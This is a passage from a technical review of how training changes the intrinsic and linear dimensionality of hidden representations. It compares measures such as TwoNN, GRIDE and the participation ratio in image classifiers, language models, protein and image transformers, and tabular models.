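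### Small starting weights

Dimension can also fall because the used directions grow. Suppose the activations of the two hidden units initially fill a square with sides of 0.001. Training then stretches the first direction to a length of 1, because the output depends on it, and leaves the second unchanged. The participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate from a modest sample both fall from about 2 to about 1, without any noise or weight decay. If the square had started with sides of 1, training would not have needed to stretch it, and the dimension would have stayed at 2.

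For this to happen, training must change only a few directions, and some evidence suggests that it does. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that the gradient of a hidden layer's weights is usually close to a matrix of rank 2.

In *KPFlow*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2025) studied how starting weights affect 500 recurrent networks that had to remember two stimuli and reproduce them after a delay. They split each change in the activations into two stages. In the first, an error changes the weights, and in the second, those changes spread through the network over time. Although the second stage could affect many directions, the first was limited to a few, about seven even with the largest starting weights.

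Before training, one network with large starting weights needed about 40 principal components to explain 95 per cent of its variance. Training reduced this number, but networks with larger starting weights still ended up with a higher dimension than those with smaller ones. The starting weights can therefore affect both the initial dimension and how much of the original variation remains after training.

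## How do the labels and the task set the dimension of the late layers?

Weight decay and gradient noise can remove directions that don't affect the output, and the task determines which directions those are. An image classifier only has to output the class, so once a layer has separated handbags from shoes, later layers can shrink the differences among handbags without increasing the loss.

### Each class shrinks towards a point

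Researchers often keep training a classifier after it has stopped making mistakes on its training images, because the cross-entropy loss can still fall. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes four changes during this stage, together named neural collapse, in 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. In the last hidden layer, the activations for each class moved towards their average, the class mean. The class means, measured from the overall average, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. The readout weights for each class lined up with that class's mean, and the network came to choose the class with the nearest mean.

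With $K$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches

$$-\frac{1}{K-1},$$

which is as far apart as $K$ directions can all be from one another. Three means form an equilateral triangle, with angles of 120° between them as seen from the centre. Four form a tetrahedron. For ten classes the angle is about 96°.

The $K$ class means span $K-1$ dimensions, just as the three corners of a triangle span two and the four corners of a tetrahedron span three. Once we subtract the overall average, the means add up to zero, so each mean is determined by the others. Their variance is the same in each of the $K-1$ directions, so their participation ratio is exactly $K-1$.

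Papyan and colleagues found that the variation within classes, relative to the variation between them, kept falling well after the networks had fitted nearly all the training images.

### What the estimators would measure

After complete collapse, only the linear dimension of the pooled classes would be above zero, at $K-1$.

In real networks, the deepest layers usually vary less within classes than earlier layers do, but they don't converge to exact collapse, according to *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022). *MahaVar* (2026) adds that complete collapse takes prolonged training after the training error reaches zero, although the trend towards it appears earlier. Some spread therefore remains within each class, and nearest-neighbour methods measure its shape rather than its size.

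Suppose there are ten classes with their means in the collapsed arrangement, and that each class also varies equally in 20 further directions. Let $s$ be the total variance within classes divided by the total variance between them. The participation ratio of the pooled cloud is

$$\frac{(1+s)^2}{\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{s^2}{20}}.$$

| Variance within classes, relative to between | Participation ratio, pooled | Intrinsic dimension of one class |
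| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24.8 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10.8 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 20 |
| 0 | 9 | 0 |

As each class shrinks, the linear measure approaches 9 smoothly, but the dimension of the class stays at 20 until the class becomes a point. TwoNN would also give about 20 until then.

Neural collapse therefore cannot by itself explain why training lowers the local dimension of the last layers. That dimension falls only if some directions within a class shrink more than others. Recanatesi and colleagues also chose the training epoch by accuracy on validation images instead of training until the loss was negligible, so their networks may not have been close to collapse.

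Pooling the classes changes what TwoNN measures if there are only a few images of each. For the last hidden layers, Ansuini and colleagues pooled roughly 2,000 images, an average of only two per category, so many images must have had at least one of their two nearest neighbours in another category. If the only other image from an image's own category is 100 times closer than the next nearest image, the distance ratio of 100 gives a single-point estimate of only 0.2. In such a sample, shrinking the classes would lower the estimate even if their shape stayed the same.

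The measured dimension can also depend on whether the images come from the training set. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that a ResNet-18's representations collapsed on the CIFAR-10 training images but not on the test images. A dimension estimated from training images may therefore be a poor guide to how the same layer represents new images.

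### A thousand classes in ten dimensions

The estimated dimension of the output layer in the ImageNet classifiers was often around ten. Ansuini and colleagues argue that this is about the lowest value possible. If each dimension can take two values, $d$ dimensions provide $2^d$ combinations, and a network needs at least one combination per class:

$$K \le 2^d .$$

For 1,000 classes, $d$ must be at least 10. This is far below the $K-1$ dimensions of neural collapse:

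| Classes | Minimum for a binary code | Linear dimension after neural collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 3.3 | 9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 999 |

The two numbers don't conflict, because one is a supposed minimum and the other describes an arrangement with the classes as far apart as possible. But I don't think the first number is a true minimum. If 1,000 points, one for each class, are spaced evenly around a circle, and each class's readout weights point towards its own point, then every point gets its highest score from the correct class. Two linear dimensions are therefore enough, and the circle has an intrinsic dimension of only 1. But neighbouring classes get almost the same score. If the correct class scores 1, the next one scores 0.99998.

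The agreement with the measurements is also weaker than it looks. The estimates of around ten came from one category at a time, and the number of categories doesn't set a minimum for how much a single category varies.

The optimal dimension may also be below $K-1$. Theorists usually explain neural collapse with a simplified model in which training can set the activations of a hidden layer freely. In *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024) studied a version with several layers after the free activations and proved that collapse in all of these layers stops being optimal once there are more than two layers or more than two classes. A penalty on the weights of many layers favours solutions of lower rank than collapse, and gradient descent found such solutions in their experiments.

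Garrod and Keating (2024), in *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, extended this result from squared error to cross-entropy. They argue that neural collapse is still common because it takes up more of the loss surface than the alternatives. It is therefore reasonable to expect representations in the last hidden layer of an ordinary classifier to have dimension $K-1$, though this is not guaranteed.

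### Training on wrong labels

The simplified model contains no images, so it predicts the same collapse whether the labels are right or wrong. Ansuini and colleagues tested this in a real network by shuffling the labels of MNIST, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. They trained the same small network they had used for the correctly labelled digits. It reached zero training error, which it could do only by memorising individual images.

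After training with correct labels, the estimated dimension fell towards the output. After training with shuffled labels, it grew considerably in the second half of the network and came close to the number of units in the output layer, the highest value possible in that layer. Both cases used the same architecture, images and number of classes, so the fall in dimension depended on how the labels were related to the images.

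Shuffling the labels probably raises the estimated dimension because the network must then separate images that look alike. Two nearly identical 3s may now be labeled 7 and 1, so the late layers have to amplify the small differences between them. Amplifying many faint variations raises the estimate, just as widening a narrow strip into a square does. This doesn't require new dimensions, since the digits already have an estimated dimension of about 13 and the output layer has only ten units.

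An experiment with a different measure appears to show the opposite. In *On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks*, Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021) gave random labels to some of the CIFAR-100 training images and trained VGG-16 until it memorised them. They measured effective dimension as defined by Cohen and colleagues, which counts only variation that affects the boundaries between classes. When they grouped the mislabelled images by their random labels, the effective dimension and effective radius of the groups fell sharply in the last layers.

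Both results can be true because the two measures capture different things. Gathering images with the same random label makes the groups easier to separate, and the effective dimension reflects this. Within a group of images that have little in common, an image's two nearest neighbors can still be almost equally far from it, which gives a high TwoNN estimate. The networks and datasets also differed, so the choice of measure may not be the only reason the results disagree.

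Stephenson and colleagues also grouped the same mislabelled images by their true labels. When accuracy on new images peaked during training, these groups were more compact in deeper layers, although the network had never received their true labels. By the end of training, the last layers had mixed the groups up again, while the early layers had hardly changed. The early layers therefore seem to reflect what the images have in common, while the last layers reflect the labels the network receives.

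### Wider layers, more classes and continuous targets

Recanatesi and colleagues found that the estimated dimensions in their networks didn't rise much when they doubled the layer widths or when they went from 10 to 100 classes. They conclude that training produces a representation with about as few dimensions as the task allows, whatever the size of the network.

The width test supports this, though it covers only one doubling in one small network. The class test is less informative than it seems, because it measured each class separately. Under neural collapse, the linear dimension of all the classes together should rise from 9 to 99, but the dimension within each class should not rise. Measuring the effect of the number of classes would require pooling them.

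The task's influence is clearer when the targets are continuous, as in the robot-control networks of Andriopoulos and colleagues. When a network predicts $n$ quantities, the counterpart of neural collapse is that the last hidden layer's activations come to lie almost entirely in an $n$-dimensional subspace. A small amount of weight decay was often enough to cause this.

The TwoNN estimate showed further compression within those directions. The six forces for one simulated robot, Halfcheetah, vary in about 5.3 dimensions. In one collapsed network, the last hidden layer had an estimated dimension of 3.6, although its activations needed five straight directions. The activations therefore lay on a curved surface of nearly four dimensions. With stronger weight decay, the estimate kept falling even after the linear measure had stopped changing.

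These estimates are low enough for TwoNN to be reliable. A layer provably cannot raise the true dimension of its input, so if the last hidden layer has fewer dimensions than the targets, the output does too. The network then can't reproduce all the ways in which the targets vary. A classifier doesn't face this limit, because its targets are separate points.

### How the compression is spread over the layers

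Neural collapse concerns the last hidden layer, but *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) notes that variation within classes also shrinks in intermediate layers. In *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast this happens in deep linear networks, which have no ReLU. For each layer $\ell$, they divide the total variance within classes by the total variance between classes and call the ratio $C_\ell$.

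Suppose there are $n$ training images per class and that the images, treated as lists of numbers, have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. To turn each image into the right label, the whole network has to stretch $K$ directions, one for each class, by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. If all $L$ layers share the work equally, each stretches these directions by $n^{1/(2L)}$. Suppose also that each layer multiplies nearly all the other directions by a small factor $\varepsilon$. The differences between images of the same class lie in these other directions. Variance is the square of length, so

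$$\frac{C_{\ell+1}}{C_\ell} \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{n^{1/L}} .$$

With 100 images per class, six layers and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, the relative variance within classes shrinks geometrically, with each layer reducing it to about 4 per cent of its previous value. Wang and colleagues also proved a lower limit on how much the class means differ in direction, and this limit rises by the same amount with each layer.

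The theorem relies on strong assumptions. The images must be nearly at right angles to each other, and there can't be more images than values in each image. CIFAR-10 breaks the second condition, with 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. The trained weights must be the smallest that fit the labels, nearly balanced between layers and close to low rank. The theorem assumes such weights rather than deriving them, though gradient descent tends towards them from suitable starting values.

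The theorem also concerns variance, not dimension. Each layer multiplies the differences within a class by almost the same factor, so the class gets smaller without changing shape. In this idealised network, the TwoNN estimate for one class would hardly change with depth, while the participation ratio of the pooled cloud would fall towards the number of classes.

Linear layers may still be a fair model of the late layers in ordinary networks. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-layer ReLU network on CIFAR-10, along with a hybrid of three ReLU layers followed by four linear ones. In both, the early layers made the classes almost separable by a flat boundary, and the rank of the representation then fell through the later layers.

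Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, found the same division of labour in larger networks. They trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations to recognise the classes. Accuracy rose through the early layers and then levelled off, sometimes less than halfway through the network. They call the layers after this point the tunnel. The table shows the layer at which the classifier reached 95 per cent of the network's final accuracy.

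| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected, 13 layers | 4 | not tested |
| VGG-19 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 20 | 29 |

They measured dimension by numerical rank, defined here as the number of directions whose variance is at least a thousandth of the largest variance. In the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19, the rank fell to roughly the number of classes. Within VGG-19's tunnel, each class contracted while the class means moved apart, which is consistent with neural collapse. In ResNet-34, the rank stayed higher and jumped at layer 29 before falling again.

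Making a fully connected network deeper lengthened only the tunnel, which always began at about the fourth layer. Wider networks usually had longer tunnels too, though ResNet-34 was an exception. Tunnels also tended to be longer when there were fewer classes. Late compression is thus partly a sign that a network has more layers than the task needs. Masarczyk and colleagues confirmed this by training shorter versions of VGG-19, which did about as well as the full network until they had fewer layers than the part before the tunnel.

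The most direct evidence about labels came from swapping tunnels between networks. VGG-19 was trained on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five. On images from the first task, the early layers saved after that task reached 92.0 per cent accuracy with their own tunnel and 92.5 per cent with the tunnel saved after the second task. The tunnel therefore doesn't seem to depend on which five classes it was trained on, but the number of classes does matter. When the tasks had different numbers of classes, the tunnel trained on more classes worked for both tasks, while the one trained on fewer did poorly on the larger task.

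### When the compression happens

In VGG-19, the numerical rank of the deeper layers fell to near the number of classes within the first 75 training steps and stayed there. In Doimo's ResNet-152, the estimated dimension of the late layers rose for 8 to 13 epochs before it fell. The results may differ because Doimo estimated dimension from neighbour distances, which can reflect many directions that have too little variance to count towards the rank. The architectures and datasets also differed.

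Class manifolds can also shrink and then grow during training. In *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with 20 hidden units to tell odd digits from even ones. They scaled each image's activations to the same length, then tracked the radius of each class and the distance between the two class centres. For the first 30 to 40 epochs, the classes contracted and moved apart. They then slowly expanded and moved closer together, but the radii and the distance did not return to their starting values.

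The expansion came from about 800 of the 8,192 training images, which the network still misclassified at the turning point. Ciceri and colleagues call these images stragglers. Stragglers tended to lie far from the centre of their class, and about 85 per cent of them were the same in networks with different starting weights. When the researchers removed the stragglers and trained again, the classes contracted throughout training. Removing the same number of images at random did not have this effect. Apparently, the network can fit the difficult images only by making its representations of the easy ones less compact.

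Shuffling the labels removed the turning point. With shuffled labels, the distance between the classes grew steadily while their radii stayed roughly constant, which fits the lack of compression in Ansuini and colleagues' MNIST experiment. Most networks trained on all the images at every step, so gradient noise can't have caused the contraction. However, these results are about size rather than dimension, and they cover only the first hidden layer; layers closer to the output behaved differently.

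Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026) report a much later and more sudden compression in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*. They generated sequences from 16 kinds of token, with each token's probabilities depending on the previous token, and trained a network with six residual blocks to fill in blanked-out tokens. The correlation between tokens died out within about five steps in some sequences and lasted about 30 in others.

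They divided the effective rank at the input to the blocks by the rank after the last block. For the short correlations, this ratio was 1.05 before training, so the profile was almost flat. After 10,000 steps it was 8.4, with the rank falling from 14.4 to 1.7 across the layers. Much of this change came late in training. The rank after the third block stayed near 8 through step 8,000 and then dropped to 3.4. The drop came between steps 9,000 and 10,000 according to the text, but a thousand steps earlier according to the figure captions. For the long correlations, the ratio after training was 1.0, so there was no compression.

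Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network discards variation that is irrelevant to the task and keeps what is relevant. The design of the experiment makes this doubtful, because the network has no attention. It processes each position separately and receives the same input at every blank. As they point out, the best it can do is predict how common each token is overall, so neither the long correlations nor the short ones help it.

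The loss also covered only the blanks, but they measured the rank on sequences without blanks, so nothing in training rewarded the network for compressing or preserving the activations they measured. Tokens are about equally common in the sequences with short correlations, while a few tokens dominate the sequences with long ones, and this difference could explain the contrast. Their formula for effective rank also doesn't subtract the average activation, so the rank would fall if training added the same large shift to every token's activation. Repeating the measurement with the average removed would show how much of the 8.4-fold compression is a real loss of variation between tokens.

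## Does the same change appear in language models and other transformers?

During training, nearest-neighbour estimates of dimensionality rise in the early and middle layers of language models, as they do in image classifiers. But in Pythia, the language model that researchers have followed most closely, they rise in the last layers too. The results so far fit the difference between the two tasks. A language model has to choose the next token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, so its last layers can discard less than those of an image classifier.

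A transformer language model gives each token of a text a vector (a list of numbers), which every layer updates in two steps. Attention mixes in information from earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward block transforms each vector separately. Both steps add their output to the existing vector, and the running total is called the residual stream. Researchers usually measure the last token's vector, because only it can hold information about the whole text and the model uses it to predict the next token.

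### A peak that appears with training

Cheng and colleagues measured Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, OLMo-7B, OPT-6.7B and Pythia-6.9B, which all have 32 layers and an ambient dimension of 4,096. The texts were 20-word passages from books, encyclopaedia articles and the Pile, a mixed corpus. From each of these three collections, they drew five samples of 10,000 passages and used GRIDE to estimate the intrinsic dimension of the vectors for the passages' last tokens.

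In every model, the estimate rose to a peak and then fell. The peak began at about layer 6 or 7 in four of the models and was mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasted from about layer 17 to layer 23, so the rise isn't always early. All five models also had a second peak towards the end, which was lower than the first except in OLMo. Cheng and colleagues also tested two models on passages of 128 tokens and got very similar results.

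Untrained models had no peak in estimated dimension across their layers. In checkpoints of Pythia, the estimate grew in every layer during training, and the profile across layers became more sharply peaked. Pythia's late layers therefore had a lower estimated dimension than the layers at the peak, but a higher one than before training. In VGG-16, by contrast, the estimated dimension of the last hidden layer was lower after training than before.

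*Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, by Emily Cheng and Richard Antonello, covers the same model at nine checkpoints, from 1,000 to 143,000 training steps. The estimate again generally grew in all layers. The peak moved during training before settling at layer 13, which would not happen if its position depended only on the architecture. Because the first checkpoint came after 1,000 steps, these measurements can't rule out a brief fall before then.

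Many more studies have measured only trained models. In *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension*, Baroni, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that intrinsic dimension peaks in the middle layers of six models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. OLMo, Pythia and Qwen had a second peak near the end. In *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Mabrok (2026) estimated the intrinsic dimension of six smaller models at only 1 to 3 per cent of the ambient dimension.

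The size of the hump also depends on where in the layer we measure it. Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, gave multiple-choice questions to 28 models and estimated dimensionality with three nearest-neighbour estimators. The hump was clear in the outputs of the feed-forward blocks but more gradual in the residual stream. We would expect this if each block adds a fairly small amount to a total that already contains the outputs of all earlier blocks.

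### What happens when the words are out of order

Cheng and colleagues also shuffled the words of each collection before cutting it into passages. The estimate then stayed low in every layer of the trained models. Shuffling removes the passages' grammar and meaning but keeps the frequency of each word, so the final words should be about as varied as in ordinary text. The number of different final words in a sample can strongly affect the estimate, but it is therefore unlikely to explain the low values here.

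Further evidence comes from comparing neighbours between layers. Cheng and colleagues took each passage's nearest neighbour in layer $A$ and found its rank $r$ in layer $B$, where the nearest passage has rank 1. They then calculated

$$\Delta(A \to B) = \frac{2}{N}\times\text{the average of } r .$$

With 10,000 passages, $\Delta$ is close to 0 if the nearest neighbours stay the same. If the two layers have nothing in common, the average rank is about 5,000 and $\Delta$ is about 1. $\Delta$ was high from the peak layers to the first layer, so passages that were close together at the peak were often far apart in the first layer.

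To find out what the new neighbours share, Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on the activations of each layer. The classifiers became worse at recovering a sentence's length around the layer where the peak began. Within the peak, they reached or came close to their highest accuracy at detecting swapped words, or a word that made no sense in its sentence. The peak therefore coincides with a change from surface features to grammar and meaning. The model can't be creating new dimensions there, because Schulte and Rügamer proved that to be impossible.

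Baroni and colleagues used more tightly controlled sentences. In one test, they joined up to four clauses either with "and", which puts them side by side, or with "that", which nests each clause inside the one before. In all six models, the nested version had the higher estimate, usually starting just before or within the peak. Because the two versions were otherwise the same, the choice of nouns and verbs can't explain this difference.

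Another of their tests shows a drawback of measuring only one token. Sentences with a clause in the middle, which people find harder to read, had a higher estimate than sentences with the clause at the end. After the peak, the difference disappeared or, in four of the six models, reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest this is because the last token belongs to the nested clause only when that clause comes at the end. The estimate may therefore depend partly on which clause the last token is in.

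### Proteins and pixels

Transformers that process other kinds of data also develop an early peak in dimensionality, but dimensionality can then fall in their middle layers. In *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023) studied two families of transformers trained without labels. ESM-2 reads proteins as sequences of amino acids and learns to fill in missing ones. Image GPT (iGPT) reads an image as a sequence of coloured pixels and learns to predict the next. Valeriani and colleagues averaged the vectors of all the tokens in each sequence and estimated dimensionality with TwoNN.

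In the trained ESM-2 models, the estimated dimensionality peaked in the first third of the network, at about 20 in the smallest model and 32 in the largest. It then fell to between 5 and 7, stayed there for more than half of the layers, and rose again at the end. In the largest iGPT model, it also peaked at 32, fell to about 22 at 30% to 40% of the way through the network, and then rose to a second, lower peak near the output.

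These features appeared at different times during training. Valeriani and colleagues measured an ESM-2 model with 650 million parameters before training and after 10,000, 30,000, 100,000 and 500,000 steps. The early peak formed first, while the rest of the profile still resembled that of the untrained network. Between 10,000 and 30,000 steps, the estimated dimension in the middle layers dropped substantially. In the last layers, it gradually rose towards its value for the input.

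Training this model thus produced both the expansion and the compression seen in image classifiers, but the compression occurred in the middle layers. The largest iGPT model changed in a similar order during training. Its profile was flat before training, like VGG-16's. An early peak formed first, then the estimated dimensionality fell at a relative depth of 0.4 and the second peak appeared.

Valeriani and colleagues compare these models to an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. The output is again an amino acid or a pixel, so the last layers need details that a classifier can drop. Consistent with this, about 80 per cent of a protein's neighbours in the middle layers of ESM-2 were distant evolutionary relatives, compared with 40 per cent in the last hidden layer. In iGPT, the share of neighbours from the same ImageNet category was highest where the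 estimated dimensionality was lowest.

The compressed middle layers therefore resemble the end of a classifier. Even the estimate of 22 is within the range that Ansuini and colleagues found for the last hidden layers of ImageNet classifiers. This agreement may be partly accidental, because averaging over the tokens lowered the estimate in an experiment on CIFAR-10, and the classifiers involved no such averaging.

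A language model also has to return to individual words at the end. Cheng and colleagues found that information about which words a passage contained declined as dimensionality rose to its peak and tended to recover afterwards. This might explain the second peak, but the number of peaks varies. In preliminary tests, Valeriani and colleagues found no second peak like iGPT's in GPT-2-XL and three peaks in a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

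Valeriani and colleagues conclude that meaning is clearest in the low-dimensional layers after the peak, whereas Cheng and colleagues conclude that it is clearest at the peak itself. Cheng and colleagues think different methods may explain part of this disagreement, because they measured the last token and trained classifiers, while Valeriani and colleagues averaged the tokens and compared neighbours. The results are easier to reconcile than the conclusions, because the classifiers' accuracy in the language models stayed high after the peak, so the low-dimensional layers still contained the information.

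### Why a linear measure can show compression instead

Linear measures often give the opposite result. *Measuring Layer-wise Intrinsic Dimensionality of FFNs in LLMs via PCA* (Kim, 2026) examined the feed-forward blocks of 58 language models with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Each block turns a token's vector into a longer list of activations, then shortens it again. Using about 100,000 tokens from 50 texts, Kim counted the principal components needed to reconstruct the longer list with an average cosine similarity of 0.99 to the original activations.

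In 76 per cent of the models, this number was higher on average in the middle third of the layers than in the outer thirds. Most of the exceptions were small models or belonged to families with fairly even profiles, such as Llama 3 and Mistral. Cheng and colleagues had found a clear peak in both families with GRIDE, so the two measures aren't always highest in the same layers. The profiles hardly depended on the texts, since those for English and Chinese had a correlation of at least 0.94 in the model that Kim tested.

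A Qwen2.5-3B model with random weights had no such hump and needed about 91 per cent of the block's width. This is close to the maximum. If the activations vary equally in all $D$ directions and we keep $d$ of them, the cosine similarity is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{D}},$$

so a similarity of 0.99 requires 98 per cent of the directions. Training could therefore hardly raise the number, but it could lower it a great deal. At a threshold of 0.97, where an even spread would require 94 per cent, 43 per cent of the width was enough for a trained model in the same study.

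The random model's linear dimension starts so high because the nonlinear function in each block bends the cloud of points into new directions. The matrix before it can't spread the vectors over more directions than they already have, even if its output vectors have more entries. As with the rolled sheet of paper, bending raises only the linear dimension and has little effect on the distances between close neighbours. An untrained network can therefore have a linear dimension near the maximum and a low nearest-neighbour estimate.

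Training can then lower one measure while raising the other. Suppose a sample consists of 1,000 tight groups of texts. Before training, the centres of the groups are all at right angles to one another, and the texts within each group vary in only two directions. After training, the centres vary in 10 directions, and the texts within each group vary in another 20, which are the same for every group. The whole cloud now spans 30 directions instead of about 1,000, but the nearest-neighbour estimate has risen from 2 to about 20.

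This example shows that the results are compatible, but it doesn't show that language models work this way. Kim also measured a different part of the layer and included every token rather than only the last one. Applying GRIDE to the same activations before and after training would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measure.

Schulte and Rügamer's argument doesn't limit the participation ratio, as *Structure is in the zoom* (2026) points out, so a hump in a linear measure is also compatible with their argument.

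Linear measures can also disagree with one another. Cheng and Antonello tested how well each layer of Pythia-6.9B predicted the brain activity of three people listening to stories. Across the layers, prediction accuracy had a correlation of 0.90 with the GRIDE estimate, 0.86 with the number of components needed for 99 per cent of the variance, and −0.05 with the participation ratio. All three comparisons used the same brain recordings, so the participation ratio must have varied across the layers very differently from the other two measures. A few directions with very high variance could cause this.

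Kim also followed 21 training runs, but the published curves do not show whether the dimension rose or fell. They give the standard deviation, across layers, of the share of its width that each layer needs. If three layers each start out needing 70 per cent of their width, this spread grows by the same amount whether the middle layer rises to 90 per cent or the outer two fall to 50. The spread grew from the first checkpoint in 20 of the runs, so the layers became less alike. In 10 runs, it later fell by more than a tenth from its highest value, and in OLMo-2-1B it fell by 60 per cent.

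The measure does seem to show where a model needs width. Kim made smaller copies of four models, keeping the total width of the feed-forward blocks the same across copies of each model. Copies with more width where the measure was high did better than copies with equal widths. For Qwen2.5-3B, the difference was 2.5 percentage points on an average of five tests. Copies with the opposite distribution did worst.

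### Three phases of pretraining

The direction of the change also depends on the stage of training. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) followed OLMo-2 and Pythia models through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They measured dimensionality as the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, mainly for the last token in the last layer.

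The linear dimension first collapsed while the learning rate was still increasing. It then grew by a factor of two to three, and fell again as the variance became concentrated in fewer directions. The intermediate layers went through the same phases. These reversals were not visible in the loss, which decreased almost steadily throughout.

Each phase coincided with a change in what the models could do. During the collapse, they produced repetitive text that ignored the context. As the dimension grew, their predictions increasingly matched how often short sequences of words occurred in the training data. This match stopped improving in the last phase, but the models kept getting better at answering factual questions. The timing alone doesn't show that the changes in dimension caused these changes in ability.

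The final fall seems to conflict with the growth of the GRIDE estimate in Pythia. As in VGG-16, the nearest-neighbour estimate may reflect many directions with too little variance to affect the linear measure much. Another experiment by Li and colleagues shows that these weaker directions matter. They removed the largest principal components from the models' representations, or kept only those, and tested the models on multiple-choice science questions:

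| Model | All directions | Without the largest 10 | Only the largest 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 84.9% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 89.3% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 96.6% | 30.8% |

The ten largest directions had almost no effect on the answers, although they strongly affect the linear measure. That measure can therefore fall even when the model loses none of the variation it uses.

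Li and colleagues reproduced similar phases in simplified models. They attribute the phases to the combination of cross-entropy loss, very unequal token frequencies, and representations with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary.

The dimension continues to change after pretraining, and whether it rises or falls depends on the training method. It rose during training on example answers, and during training on pairs of answers where people had preferred one. It fell during reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematical problems. This reinforcement learning also made the models' answers less varied. The differences between layers are more stable. The spread that Kim measured changed by at most 10 per cent in ordinary post-training.

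### Random and language-trained starts

Many developers take a model already trained on language and train it for another task. The weights before training are then no longer random, which can reverse the result. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Qwen3-0.6B to predict time series, such as hourly measurements. One copy started with random weights and the other with those from language training. The measure was again the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues, averaged over the 28 layers.

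| Starting weights | Before training on time series | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | about 440 | about 10 |
| Language-trained | about 50 | about 27 |

When both copies were trained on the same task, the random copy lost dimensions in nearly all its layers, including the middle ones, within the first 500 steps. The language-trained copy lost dimensions in its early and late layers but gained them in its middle layers, roughly the 8th to the 17th.

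The copies nevertheless ended up with similar representations. Roger and colleagues gave both copies simple waves and compared their representations in a middle layer. The similarity was between 0.86 and 0.99, where 1 means the representations are identical apart from rotation and size. Most of the difference in how much training changed the dimension thus came from the starting point.

The measured change in dimension also depends on the inputs. When Roger and colleagues gave the language-trained copy ordinary text, its linear dimension fell from about 165 to about 25 during training on time series, and its predictions of text became much worse. This compression was far stronger than the compression measured on time series, the task the model was learning. The experiment used one small model and one collection of time series, so the exact numbers may not carry over to other models or datasets.

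### Models for tables

TabPFN-3, a transformer for tables of data, provides the clearest control with random weights. It receives a table in which some rows have labels and predicts the labels of the other rows without further training. Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Depth Help?*, measured its 24 main layers on 272 datasets by counting the components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance. The count rose steeply in the early layers, stayed high in the middle and fell near the output.

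Gong and colleagues then replaced the trained weights with random ones, either in these 24 layers or in the whole model. They described each profile with two ratios. The rise is the highest count divided by the first layer's count, and the fall is the highest count divided by the last layer's count. Both ratios are 1 for a flat profile.

| Model | Rise | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TabPFN-3, trained (four datasets) | 2.9 to 7.5 | 2.1 to 3.3 |
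| TabPFN-3, random weights (same datasets) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TabPFN-v2 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| TabICL | 1.8 | 3.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| FT-Transformer | 1.1 | 2.3 |

The hump in TabPFN-3 therefore comes from training, at least on these four datasets. In VGG-16, by contrast, the same kind of count had much the same profile before and after training. The ratios don't include the height of the flat profile, so we can't tell from them whether the trained model's last layers have more or fewer dimensions than the random model's.

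The other TabPFN and TabICL models are also pretrained and learn each new table from its labelled rows. They all show a rise and a fall, but the relative sizes of the two vary widely. Gong and colleagues trained FT-Transformer, an ordinary supervised model, directly on the labels, and its count fell with hardly any earlier rise. Supervised training can't be the only reason for this, because supervised image classifiers show an early rise, although that rise was measured with a nearest-neighbour estimate.

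Gong and colleagues also trained very small versions of TabPFN. Versions with three or four layers expanded the representation without compressing it again, while a version with five layers expanded it and then compressed it. The component counts were only 1 or 2, so the whole effect is a change of one component.

### Which half of the pattern holds

Transformers measured with nearest neighbours show the same early expansion as image classifiers. The dimensionality of the last layers falls below its untrained level mainly in linear measures, which can also show compression in the early layers. Unless noted otherwise, the table gives the change from before training to after.

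| Model | Measure | Early and middle layers | Last layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-6.9B, language | GRIDE | Up | Up |
| ESM-2, proteins | TwoNN | Early layers up, middle layers down | Up |
| iGPT, images | TwoNN | Early peak, then a dip | Second peak |
| Pythia and OLMo-2, language | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues | Down, up, then down again | Down, up, then down again |
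| Qwen2.5-3B, language | Components inside the feed-forward block | Early layers down, middle layers less so | Down |
| Qwen3-0.6B, time series, random start | Exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues | Down | Down |
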